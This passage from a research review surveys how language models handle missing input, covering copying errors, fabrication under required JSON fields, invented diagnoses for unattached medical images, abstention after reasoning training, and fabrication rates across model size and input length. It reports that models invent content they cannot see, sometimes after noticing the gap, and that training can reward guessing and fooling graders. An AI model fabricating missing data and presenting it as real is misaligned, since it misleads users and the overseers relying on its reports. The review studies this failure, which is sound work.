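Language models are surprisingly unreliable at exact copying. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings made up of two symbols, such as 0 and 1, and to turn lists of measurements into computer code. All three models often made mistakes, and on longer inputs they frequently got fewer than half of the examples right. They did worse when the text was more repetitive.

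Wen and colleagues argue that models keep their place by matching the last few tokens with a similar stretch of the input and writing whatever came next there, rather than by counting positions. This works well in ordinary prose, where few phrases recur, but a repeated stretch gives several possible places to continue from. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found the same pattern in models that could copy random strings accurately. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 variously wrote too many, stopped early or returned nothing. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) also found errors in less artificial text, across long passages of many kinds and often near the beginning or end. Training doesn't rule out such errors. As *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains, it reduces the average error per token, which doesn't guarantee that a long output will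 be perfect.

This fits the differences between the domains. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95% on number sequences and 31% on pull requests. The hypothesis of Fu and colleagues doesn't explain that difference, because a gap has no key whether the text is a poem, a number sequence or a pull request. Code has many near-identical lines, which make it easy to lose one's place. Most numbers in a sequence are distinct, and a missing number also breaks the pattern if the sequence is ordered.

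Tong and colleagues provide more direct evidence that matching matters. They deleted the same lines each time but varied the spaces they inserted inside words, which changed how the text divided into tokens. Scores on contracts and maths problems fell as they added spaces, then partly recovered once nearly every character stood alone. On pull requests, however, a regular pattern of spaces raised the scores of all three models, probably because it broke up long names in the code. These changes must therefore come from how easily the models could match the remaining text.

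Copying errors can't explain the contrast between added and deleted lines, because models had to reproduce added lines just as exactly, under the same scoring, and did so almost perfectly on poems. The need to match long texts can't fully explain it either, because a similar contrast appears without them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, some of which had a wrong answer added or a correct one removed. In one set of lists, the strongest reviewer caught 94% of the additions and objected to something in 64% of the lists with nothing added, so it had some ability to tell the two kinds of list apart. It caught 64% of the omissions but also proposed an addition to 54% of the complete lists, and the difference between those two rates could be due to chance.

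A reviewer in that experiment has to think of the missing answer, whereas AbsenceBench includes the missing line in the original document. So the asymmetry between additions and omissions probably has more than one cause. The lack of a key may be one of them, but no experiment has separated its effect from the effects of document order or the difficulty of matching the documents.

### Attention features that depend on absence

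Claude Sonnet 4's results on poems and numbers make it seem unlikely that models need a new architecture to handle absence well, although Fu and colleagues suggest they may. Work on a much smaller model also shows how ordinary attention can respond to the absence of something.

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for features in GPT-2 small, which are patterns in the model's internal numbers that correspond to something recognisable in the text. One feature became active at the end of web addresses, when "com" followed a colon and two slashes, but the word "twitter" in the text suppressed it. When active, the feature therefore indicated both the presence of a web address and the absence of "twitter". Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, and they call the word that switches the feature off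 a distractor.

The mechanism depends on attention weights adding up to 1. As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose the query for "com" gives the slashes a score of 2 and some neutral word a score of 0. The slashes then get 88% of the weight. If the slashes have a value of 1 and the neutral word a value of 0, the output is 0.88, and the feature is active. Now add "twitter", with a score of 3 and a value of −0.5. It gets 71% of the weight and the slashes' share falls to 26%, so the output drops to about −0.09 and the feature switches off. The model can therefore detect that "twitter" is absent without a query that matches a gap, because the slashes keep most of the weight when "twitter" isn't there.

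Friedman and colleagues checked this by placing distractors at the start of texts that normally activated a feature. Each extra copy weakened the feature further. Absence rules were also common. The lowest of the paper's several estimates is just over a quarter of the features in the first layer.

Each absence rule concerns a particular word or kind of word, which the model learned to respond to in training. A model can't have learned a rule for line 47 of a poem that someone pastes in today. To notice that this line is missing, it needs a general way to compare one text with another. So absence rules show that a transformer can represent an absence, but not that it can find an arbitrary one.

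### From AbsenceBench to ordinary requests

In AbsenceBench, unlike in a normal request, the user asks directly what is missing and supplies the original for comparison. Someone who asks for a comparison of three articles and forgets to paste in the third does neither. Fu and colleagues therefore think AbsenceBench may overestimate how well models would cope in practice, and warn that a model could solve it and still handle omissions badly.

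It could also underestimate them. Finding 50 missing lines in a 500-line poem takes hundreds of comparisons, but a model can tell that one of three articles is missing by looking for three texts and finding two. The request also names the missing item, so "Article 3" is in the input and has its own keys. The model only has to check whether any text goes with it. GPT-4o scored 42% at finding missing lines in AbsenceBench but flagged only 6% to 12% of the gaps in FaithQA. The two figures measure different things, but the difficulty of the search probably doesn't explain the low rate in FaithQA.

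The explanation about keys is weakest when the input contains an empty label, such as the heading "Article 3:" with nothing under it. Like the marker in AbsenceBench, the heading gives the model something to attend to where the text is missing. So does an unfilled template placeholder, like those in some of Anthropic's incomplete prompts. If a model invents an article under an empty heading, the lack of a key can't be the reason.

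## Why models answer even when they can tell something is missing

A model can detect a gap and still fail to report it, as some did in FaithQA when they called an article hypothetical and then used it. One way to test whether a model detected a gap it didn't report is to keep the input the same and change only the answer format. If the model reports the gap in one format but makes up the missing content in another, difficulty in detecting the gap can't explain the difference.

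Usman (2026) ran this experiment on thirteen models in *PhantomFill*. The inputs include 40 social media posts on subjects such as health, city policy and money. Each post comes with the number of likes and replies it received (for example, 12,400 likes and 870 replies) but not the text of any reply. The model has to describe how people are reacting. Usman counts any concrete claim about what people are saying, thinking or feeling as fabrication, because the input contains nothing they wrote.

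### The same question in three formats

Two of the formats use JSON, a way of writing data that other programs can easily read. A JSON reply contains named fields, each with a value, such as "sentiment": "positive". Companies use these replies to fill databases and dashboards. A schema lists the fields and what each may contain. Some fields accept any text, while others accept only values from a fixed list, such as "positive", "negative" or "mixed".

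Each model answered in these formats:

- **Prose**, in two to four sentences.
- **A form with an escape value.** Every field accepts an honest way out, which is "insufficient_evidence" in closed lists and an empty value elsewhere.
- **A form with required fields.** The model has to choose a sentiment from a closed list, name a minimum number of themes and give a representative quote. No field has a value for missing evidence.

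The table shows the fabrication rates of seven models, in percent. Each rate comes from 40 trials, except for Claude Opus 4.8, which had 53 trials with each form.

| Model | Prose | Form with escape value | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
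| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

The other six, all small open-weight models, fabricated in at least 82% of prose answers, at least 98% of forms with an escape value, and every form with required fields.

The clearest result came from GPT-5.5, which made a claim about the missing replies in only one of 40 prose trials. It used the escape value whenever it had one. With required fields and no escape value, it fabricated an answer every time, for example by reporting that opinion was "mixed" and listing three themes from replies it had never received. Given the number of trials, its true fabrication rate could be as high as 13% in prose and as low as 91% with required fields, so chance can't account for the difference. GPT-5.5 was almost as careful in prose as it was with an escape value, even though only the escape value hinted that evidence might be missing,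 as the marker did in AbsenceBench.

Results for most of the other models don't separate detection from reporting as clearly. All the open-weight models fabricated in at least 65% of their prose answers, so they may not have noticed the gap, or they may have taken 12,400 likes as a sign of approval. Haiku did the opposite of GPT-5.5, fabricating in over half of its prose answers but refusing all 40 forms with required fields and explaining why it couldn't fill them in honestly. The differences among the three Claude models don't follow their size.

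### Closed lists and free text

Usman repeated the experiment with 20 customer support tickets. Each ticket includes details such as call length, priority and the number of earlier contacts, but in place of the customer's words it has a note that there is no transcript. The form has fields for the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a representative quote. GPT-5.5 again fabricated answers only when the fields were required, and it did so for all 20 tickets.

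GPT-5.5 chose a concrete sentiment from the closed list all 20 times. For example, it might report that a customer was "frustrated" on a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. It made up complaints on 3 tickets, but it never made up a quote and wrote "no quote available" in that field.

GPT-5.5 wrote that it had no quote, so it had evidently detected that the customer's words were missing, yet it gave an unsupported sentiment in the same reply. This is the study's best evidence that reporting can fail even when the model detects the gap.

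The 100% figure counts a reply as fabricated if it contains even one concrete value, but on most tickets GPT-5.5 made something up only in the field that had no room for a caveat. Usman concludes that the risky fields are closed lists without an escape value and lists with a minimum length. The tickets support the claim about closed lists better than the one about minimum lengths, since GPT-5.5 mostly avoided inventing complaints. Even one made-up field can do harm, though. A dashboard that counts frustrated customers uses only the sentiment field, so the person looking at the total never sees the note about the quote.

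The three Claude models never fabricated on the tickets in any format, although Sonnet had done so on 90% of the social media forms. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage inventing an individual's words more than it discourages inventing a description of a crowd. The ticket form also has a field for a quote, which makes the gap harder to overlook. General caution doesn't explain the refusals, because GPT-5.5 and the Claude models all filled in every field correctly when the ticket included a transcript.

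If a model refuses in prose, a program that expects a form usually can't read the explanation and may treat it as a crash. On the tickets, Opus avoided part of this problem by returning a JSON form of its own, with one field marking the data as insufficient and another giving the reason.

### Forms that rule out a refusal

A model given a form in its instructions can still ignore the form and refuse in prose, as Haiku did. Usman removed that option with constrained decoding. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one. In constrained decoding, the program first discards every token that would break the form's rules.

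Usman tested five open-weight models this way on the social media posts, with 40 trials for each version of the form. Without an escape value, the models fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials, which was almost inevitable because the closed lists contained no honest option. With an escape value, all five models fabricated in every trial, even though an honest option was always available. They never used it for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, but used it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy.

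Usman takes this as a sign that the models use the escape value only when they can still give an answer, but there is little data to support that conclusion. Qwen 2.5 7B used the escape value 9 times, Llama 3.1 8B used it 3 times, and the other three models never used it. The test shows that the models fabricate even when the form allows an honest answer. It can't show that they had detected the gap, because all five had also fabricated in most of their prose answers. Usman did not run the test on GPT-5.5, the model with the clearest separation between detection and reporting.

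Another test added an instruction not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma 4 model. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it left every field empty, and Opus mostly refused with or without the instruction. With only ten trials per model, even a model that fabricated every time could have a true rate of about 70%, so the test may have missed a modest effect. Still, developers can't assume that an instruction that works in prose will work in a form.

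Usman is the study's only author, and each cell has between 10 and 53 trials on made-up inputs. A language model graded the prose answers, and simple code graded the forms. Usman ran GPT-5.5 and the Claude models through their makers' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman says such instructions would make the effect look smaller, but they could also make it look larger, since a coding tool might well tell a model to follow output formats exactly.

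### Questions about a missing image

OpenAI found a similar conflict in its own models, using images instead of text. It removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and measured how often a model answered anyway. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, o3, an earlier reasoning model, answered 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

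To counter this kind of failure, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some tasks had broken tools, and others were user requests with important content removed. The drop from 87% to 9% suggests that such training can greatly reduce the failure. However, OpenAI's examples of these tasks include a question about an unavailable image, so the test doesn't show how GPT-5 would handle a less familiar gap.

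Later models did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives these rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, both with reasoning:

| Rules for the answer's format | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

A strict rule might require the model to output only an integer, which leaves no room to say that the image is missing. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 prioritized following such instructions over abstaining. This agrees with Usman's result for required fields, which came from a different kind of input. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose by 20 percentage points under lenient rules. The increase from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret because the GPT-5 card doesn't separate strict rules from lenient ones and the two versions of the test may differ.

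OpenAI's estimate of the deception rate in real use fell from 7.7% to 1.6% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the increase was not part of a general decline in honesty.

An invented description of a medical image could do more harm than a wrong number from a chart. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes an experiment in which Siddharth Vohra, a master's student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini about chest X-rays, brain scans and skin images without attaching them. Vohra varied the patient's age, gender and race across 12 profiles. The models invented a diagnosis in about 18% of nearly 11,700 responses and declined to answer in the rest because there was no image.

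The invented diagnoses varied with the patient's details. Claude suggested melanoma, a skin cancer, in nearly every response to a 65-year-old white man asking about a mole. GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease, for about 77% of young Black patients with chest X-ray questions. If these figures cover all responses and not only the invented diagnoses, some patients were far more likely to get an invented diagnosis than the 18% average suggests. The models seem to have rewritten the task from reading an image to naming a disease that fits a person of that description. This becomes silent invention when the model presents the result as a reading of the image.

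Equivalent figures for 2026 models are scarce. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no missing-image result. Anthropic's closest equivalent is its test of Claude Mythos Preview on incomplete prompts.

The same card has a test that separates detection from reporting, using made-up concepts instead of missing files. Anthropic asked each model directly whether a concept existed, then asked how people typically apply it. The second question assumes the concept exists, so the model would have to challenge that assumption, as with FaithQA's request about Article 3. A model that rejects the concept in its first answer but explains how to apply it in its second has recognised the problem and failed to mention it. Mythos Preview was the most consistent of the models compared.

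Newer Claude models still sometimes give confident answers when they are unsure. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it found a surprising number of such cases. A model can also become more honest about missing input while becoming less honest about missing knowledge. Claude Mythos 5.1 makes up inputs less often than earlier models, but Anthropic found that it abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory.

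### Why training favours an answer

Usman suggests that models answer because developers train them to treat a correct format as a firm rule and declining to answer as only a preference, so they follow the format when the two conflict. Other researchers argue more broadly that training and testing reward almost any answer over none.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model to a student facing a hard exam. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being correct, the expected scores are

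guessing: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: 0

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. If a model's guess has probability p of being right, guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the expected score for guessing is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so guessing is better only when p is greater than one half. Kalai and colleagues want the existing, widely used tests to stop penalising expressions of uncertainty. They think adding more tests for hallucination would not be enough while the main leaderboards still reward guesses.

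This arithmetic explains some cases of missing input better than others. A random choice from a list of four values is right a quarter of the time, and a guessed integer is sometimes right too. But a model would almost never guess correctly what an unidentified Article 3 argues, so exact grading would rarely reward a guess.

Graders who judge by impression could give models a reason to answer anyway. Developers often train models on human ratings, either directly or through a reward model, a second model trained to predict those ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference, so a plausible made-up answer can score higher than an admission of ignorance. A rater who sees three neat article summaries may not scroll up to check that all three articles were there.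 OpenAI also warns that models may learn to trick fallible graders even when the models' own reasoning shows uncertainty.

### Reasoning training and the final answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence about training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, which include more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have false premises or concern things nobody knows, but many lack a necessary detail. The researchers made some of these by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

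One study compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on maths and science, where the training had improved accuracy on answerable questions. The reasoning models often invented the missing part of a problem and then solved it.

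When s1.1's reasoning limit was raised from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed about the same on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The models expressed more doubt in their reasoning than in their final answers. A model could note that a problem lacked information and still end with a definite number. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem has a solution but don't abstain when it has none. But some of the written doubt may mean little. Training encourages s1.1 to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstention, they also wrongly counted more responses to answerable questions as abstentions.

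In AbsenceBench, by contrast, reasoning slightly improved models' ability to find missing lines. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that detecting a gap and reporting it are separate abilities and that training can improve one while harming the other.

To see which kind of training matters, Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series whose developers released a version of the model after each of three stages:

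1. **Imitation of example answers.** Abstention improved on most kinds of question but fell sharply where the context lacked a necessary detail. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples included too few such questions.
2. **Learning from preferences between answers.** Abstention again improved on most kinds of question.
3. **Rewards for answers that a program can check.** Abstention got worse.

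The third stage used maths problems and instructions with checkable requirements, so it rewarded both giving a definite answer and following the request closely. That fits the explanations from Usman and from Kalai and colleagues, but the experiment can't show which reward caused the decline. The drop in the first stage also shows that rewards for correct answers aren't the only cause.

The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and the automatic grader disagreed with human labels 12% of the time. Reasoning training also need not reduce abstention. OpenAI reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 abstained on 53% of unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench, compared with 44% for o3. The gain was much larger on missing images, so rewarding honest admissions seems to have helped most with gaps like those in the training.

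### When a stated assumption is enough

Some users would rather get an answer based on a reasonable assumption than a question. Someone who asks what to pack for a weekend in Lisbon, without giving the month, may be happy with a list that starts "Assuming you're going in summer". OpenAI tracks unnecessary requests for confirmation as a fault in its models. But a model can also ask too little. In OpenAI's health tests, GPT-5.4 asks for much less context than GPT-5.2, which makes its answers more precise when it already has enough but weaker when information may be missing.

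A stated assumption works when there is a sensible default, the user can easily see and correct it, and a mistake would do little harm in the meantime. The packing list meets all three conditions. If the model doesn't state its assumption, the user can't easily see or correct it, even if the default is sensible.

Sometimes the model can avoid making an assumption. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and its owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. A model can explain that the dose is 5 mg times the weight in kilograms, so a 10 kg dog would get 50 mg, and ask what the dog weighs. If it silently assumed 10 kg, the owner of a 3 kg dog would give more than three times the prescribed dose.

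A model has no sensible default to use when Article 3 or an X-ray is missing. It could state that it was guessing from the patient's age and race, but the guess would contain no information about what the image showed, which is what the patient asked.

Researchers also disagree about how to score a stated assumption. Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats and partial answers as abstention, while OpenAI's missing-image test measures whether the model attempts an answer, so the same reply could pass one test and fail the other.

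The support tickets are a borderline case because three earlier contacts and a high priority suggest that a customer is unhappy, and a manager might find that inference useful. A model writing prose can say that the customer is probably frustrated, judging by the earlier contacts, but a model choosing from a closed list can only enter "frustrated", which looks the same as a value based on the customer's own words.

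## The effect of model size and input length

The better evidence on model size and input length comes from tests done after FaithQA, in which models are asked questions that a set of documents can't answer. In the largest of these tests, the biggest model in a series usually fabricated less than the smallest, and most models fabricated more when the input was very long. Hao and colleagues had concluded from FaithQA that larger models do slightly better when an input is missing, and that models overlook gaps partly because the inputs are long. Their figures don't support the first claim, and their experiment didn't test the second.

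### Larger and smaller models in FaithQA

FaithQA includes two pairs of models from the same series, GPT-4o with the lighter GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B with Llama 3 8B. (70B means 70 billion parameters.) The table shows the larger model's lead over the smaller one in each pair. Leads are in percentage points for Perfect rate and in points on a scale of 0 to 10 for Constraint Score, which gives partial credit.

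| Task | GPT-4o's lead, Perfect rate | GPT-4o's lead, Constraint Score | Llama 70B's lead, Perfect rate | Llama 70B's lead, Constraint Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of facts | +13 | +0.76 | +11 | +0.41 |
| Stories | +7 | +0.24 | +4 | +0.34 |
| Poems | +10 | +0.50 | +24 | +0.93 |
| Response Evaluation, input missing | −2 | +0.29 | −4 | −0.80 |
| Relationships, article missing | −2 | +0.73 | −4 | −0.59 |
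| Summary, article missing | −1 | −0.11 | −3 | +0.11 |

When an input was missing, the smaller model had the higher Perfect rate in all six comparisons. Mistral 7B, which has about a tenth as many parameters as Llama 3 70B, had the highest rate of all seven models on two of the three tasks. However, each rate comes from 150 answers, so any one of the six differences could be chance, and in the breakdown by missing part, GPT-4o was ahead of GPT-4o mini, 25% to 19%. These results don't show that smaller models are better at flagging gaps, but nothing in the Perfect rates suggests that larger models are better.

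On Constraint Score, the larger model scored higher in three comparisons and the smaller model in three. Partial credit may help larger models, since a fuller answer can meet more of the constraints while still ignoring the missing input. Mistral 7B had the lowest Constraint Score on all three missing-input tasks, including the two on which it had the best Perfect rate.

Hao and colleagues checked the differences between models with a paired t-test, which divides the average lead by its standard error:

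t = average lead ÷ (standard deviation of the leads ÷ √number of tasks)

For GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini in Perfect rate, this gives t = 4.17 ÷ (6.68 ÷ √6) = 1.53. The p-value is the probability that either model would lead by at least this much if the two were equally good. With six tasks, it should be calculated from the t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The paper states five degrees of freedom, but its p-values match the normal distribution, which makes every result look more certain than it is. For example, the paper reports a p-value of 0.0029 for GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini in Constraint Score, but the correct value is 0.031.

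The choice of tasks is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Three of the six tasks have no missing input, and the larger models' entire lead in Perfect rate comes from those three. GPT-4o leads by a total of 30 points on them and trails by a total of 5 on the other three. An average over all six therefore can't show whether size helps with missing input. Neither pair of models differs significantly in Perfect rate anyway.

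By the paper's own definition, a fact-check would catch a larger share of failures in larger models than in smaller ones, although Hao and colleagues also claim that fact-checking becomes less useful as models grow. Their evidence is the share of failed fact lists that were nonetheless factually accurate, which a fact-check would let through. That share averages 47% for GPT-4o and 74% for GPT-4o mini, and 79% for Llama 3 70B and 90% for Llama 3 8B.

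Hao and colleagues infer an effect of length from the fact that models did worse on requests with articles than on short requests for lists or poems. The requests with articles were longer, but they were also the only ones with something missing. To isolate length, the researchers would have had to vary the length of the articles while keeping the gap the same, which they didn't do.

### Questions about people who don't exist

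Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, introduced a test called RIKER that allows for comparisons by both size and length. It works as follows:

1. A program fills a database with invented people, companies and facts.
2. Templates turn the database into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same people appear in several documents, as they would in a real company's files.
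3. The program writes questions and takes the correct answers from the database.
4. It adds questions that the documents can't answer. Some concern a person or company that appears in no document. Others ask for an optional detail that a particular lease leaves out, such as the deposit for a pet.
5. The model receives the documents with a question, and code compares its reply with the answer key.

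For the questions in step 4, the only correct replies are "unknown", "not applicable" or an equivalent. The program takes the absent names from the same pool as the real ones, so they look just as plausible. Because no language model writes the documents or grades the replies, RIKER avoids the main weakness of FaithQA's scoring.

The questions about absent people resemble a request about a contract that the application never loaded, while the questions about absent details are closer to Mohammadi's case of a document that doesn't cover what the user asks. The published fabrication rates combine both kinds of question, so they don't show which kind is harder.

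The answer format may also cause some of the fabrication. RIKER's questions include instructions such as "Reply with only the number", and GPT-5.2 answered far more questions about missing images when the format was that strict. If the unanswerable questions include the same instructions, a model that can detect that a person is absent might still give a number.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran RIKER on 35 open-weight models with about 32,000 tokens of documents. Roig also tested 26 of these models at 128,000 tokens and 11 at 200,000 (roughly 150,000 English words). Each model answered every question eight times at each of four temperature settings. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The models processed 172 billion tokens in total.

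Each fabrication rate below is the model's lowest at that input length across the temperatures and hardware tested. At 32,000 tokens, Z.ai's GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate, 1.19%. The median model fabricated answers to about 26% of the unanswerable questions, and the worst, IBM's Granite 4.0 H Tiny, to 78%. Most of the printed rates are multiples of 1/1,008, which implies that 126 questions were each asked eight times. GLM 4.5 would then have fabricated 12 answers out of 1,008.

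Temperature made little consistent difference. A setting above zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, and zero did in the other 42. Results can also differ slightly between identical servers. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B fabricated 24.0% of the time on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type, so a difference of two or three percentage points between models means little.

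### Size within a model series

Roig concludes that a model's family predicts fabrication better than its size does. The differences between families are large, but size also matters within a family. This table gives the fabrication rates (in percent) at 32,000 tokens for every series whose model names or published sizes make the size order clear.

| Series | Models, smallest to largest | Fabrication rates, in the same order |
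|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | 40.0, 49.5, 26.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 47.4, 42.3 |
| Llama 4 | Scout, Maverick | 44.4, 28.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14B, 32B, 72B | 25.6, 21.4, 21.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 7B, 14B | 45.8, 25.8 |
| Qwen3 | 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 57.4, 27.5, 20.6, 21.0 |
| Qwen3, July 2025 update | 4B, 30B, 235B | 25.3, 36.1, 19.8 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 30B, 480B | 40.2, 12.2 |
| GLM 4.5 | Air, full model | 3.4, 1.2 |

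In all nine series, the largest model fabricated less than the smallest. The rates for Llama 3.1 8B and 405B differ by more than 13 points, although Roig calls them similar and describes Llama 3.1 as prone to fabrication at every size. Fabrication didn't fall steadily with size, though. Llama 3.1 70B fabricated more than the 8B model, and in Qwen3 nearly all the improvement came before 14B.

Model size is a poor guide to fabrication rates across different series. GLM 4.5 Air fabricated 3.4% of the time, while the much larger Llama 3.1 405B fabricated 26.5% of the time. Size is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3 Next, for example, has 80 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. It fabricated 7.0% of the time, less than any of the Llama models.

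Training can change the fabrication rate without changing the model's size. The July 2025 update of Qwen3 4B cut its rate from 57.4% to 25.3%. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 are also the same size, but their rates are 26.5% and 6.4%. Newer versions aren't always better. The rate rose from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 7.0% for GLM 4.6 and 16.3% for GLM 4.7. Model family is therefore also a rough guide, and someone choosing a model would do better to look up the result for that exact version.

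The advantage of size can also disappear in long inputs. At 200,000 tokens, the updated Qwen3 4B fabricated 26.0% of the time and the 235B model 33.2%. The larger model was still more accurate overall at that length, with 70% accuracy compared with 52% for the 4B model.

### Fabrication in longer inputs

According to Roig, fabrication rates rise steeply with input length, and at 200,000 tokens no model has a rate below 10%. Different sets of models were tested at each length, so comparing the overall results could mislead. It is fairer to compare only the 11 models tested at all three lengths.

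| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 4B (updated) | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3 235B, compressed | 23.3% | 21.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 30B (updated) | 36.1% | 35.1% | 41.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
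| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 40.2% | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.4% | 52.2% | 52.1% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| **Average** | **23.6%** | **26.6%** | **39.1%** |

All 11 models fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, though the difference for Qwen3 4B was negligible. Most of the increase came after 128,000 tokens. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, three of the 11 models fabricated less, and the group's average fabrication rate rose by only three percentage points. Across the 26 models tested at both of those lengths, the average also rose only slightly, from 28.1% to 30.4%.

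GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 account for more than half of the total increase between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. Without them, the average rises more gradually, from 26.3% to 29.8% and then 34.8%. GLM 4.6 largely failed at 200,000 tokens, even though it supports inputs of that length. Its accuracy on questions about a single document fell from 95% to 58%, so it was missing facts that were in the input as well as inventing others.

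No model stays below 10%, but five of the seven that were below 10% at 32,000 tokens, including GLM 4.5, were never tested at 200,000 because they don't support inputs that long. Qwen3 Next missed the threshold by a quarter of a point. DeepSeek V3.1 and MiniMax M2 had each risen by only about one point by 128,000 tokens, so a model with similar training and a longer limit might have stayed below 10%. Seven of the 11 models are versions of Qwen3, so the 11 results aren't all independent.

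The earlier RIKER study confirms GLM 4.6's sharp rise in fabrication but gives only weak support for a general effect of length. Seven of its 11 models fabricated less at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000. However, its rates imply only 11 unanswerable questions at the shorter length, and Roig attributes at least one odd result, Qwen3 Next's fabrication rate of 41%, to this small number. Between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, where there were more questions, the average fabrication rate rose from 33% to 40%. Most of that increase came from GLM 4.6, whose rate rose from 23% to 79%.

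Qwen3 Next's fabrication rate also changed far more with the set of questions than with an increase in input length from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the rate was 41% in the first study's main test, 20% in a follow-up with 600 questions, and 7% in the 2026 study. (The text of the first study gives the follow-up's length as 128,000 tokens, but the token counts fit 32,000.)

It is also unclear whether length itself causes the rise. RIKER lengthens an input by adding documents of the same kinds. In the first study, the three lengths had 110, 369 and 637 documents. A longer input therefore contains more leases for other tenants, which gives a model more chances to confuse one of those tenants with a tenant who doesn't exist. An experiment could separate the two effects by adding unrelated text, such as chapters from novels, and keeping the number of leases the same.

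### Finding a fact and rejecting one

A model can be good at finding facts but bad at recognising that one is absent. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air answered 91% of single-document questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90%. But on unanswerable questions, Air fabricated answers 3% of the time and Llama did so 50% of the time.

A model's ability to find information can differ from its ability to notice that information is missing, because the two require different judgements. To find a tenant's rent, a model only has to pick the lease that best fits the question. If the tenant isn't in the documents, some lease still fits best, and the model has to decide that it doesn't fit well enough. Similarly, attention weights always add up to 1, so even when nothing matches well, the closest matches still share all the weight.

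A simple calculation shows why more documents could make rejection harder. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of mistaking any one document for the one in the question, and these mistakes are independent. With N documents, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

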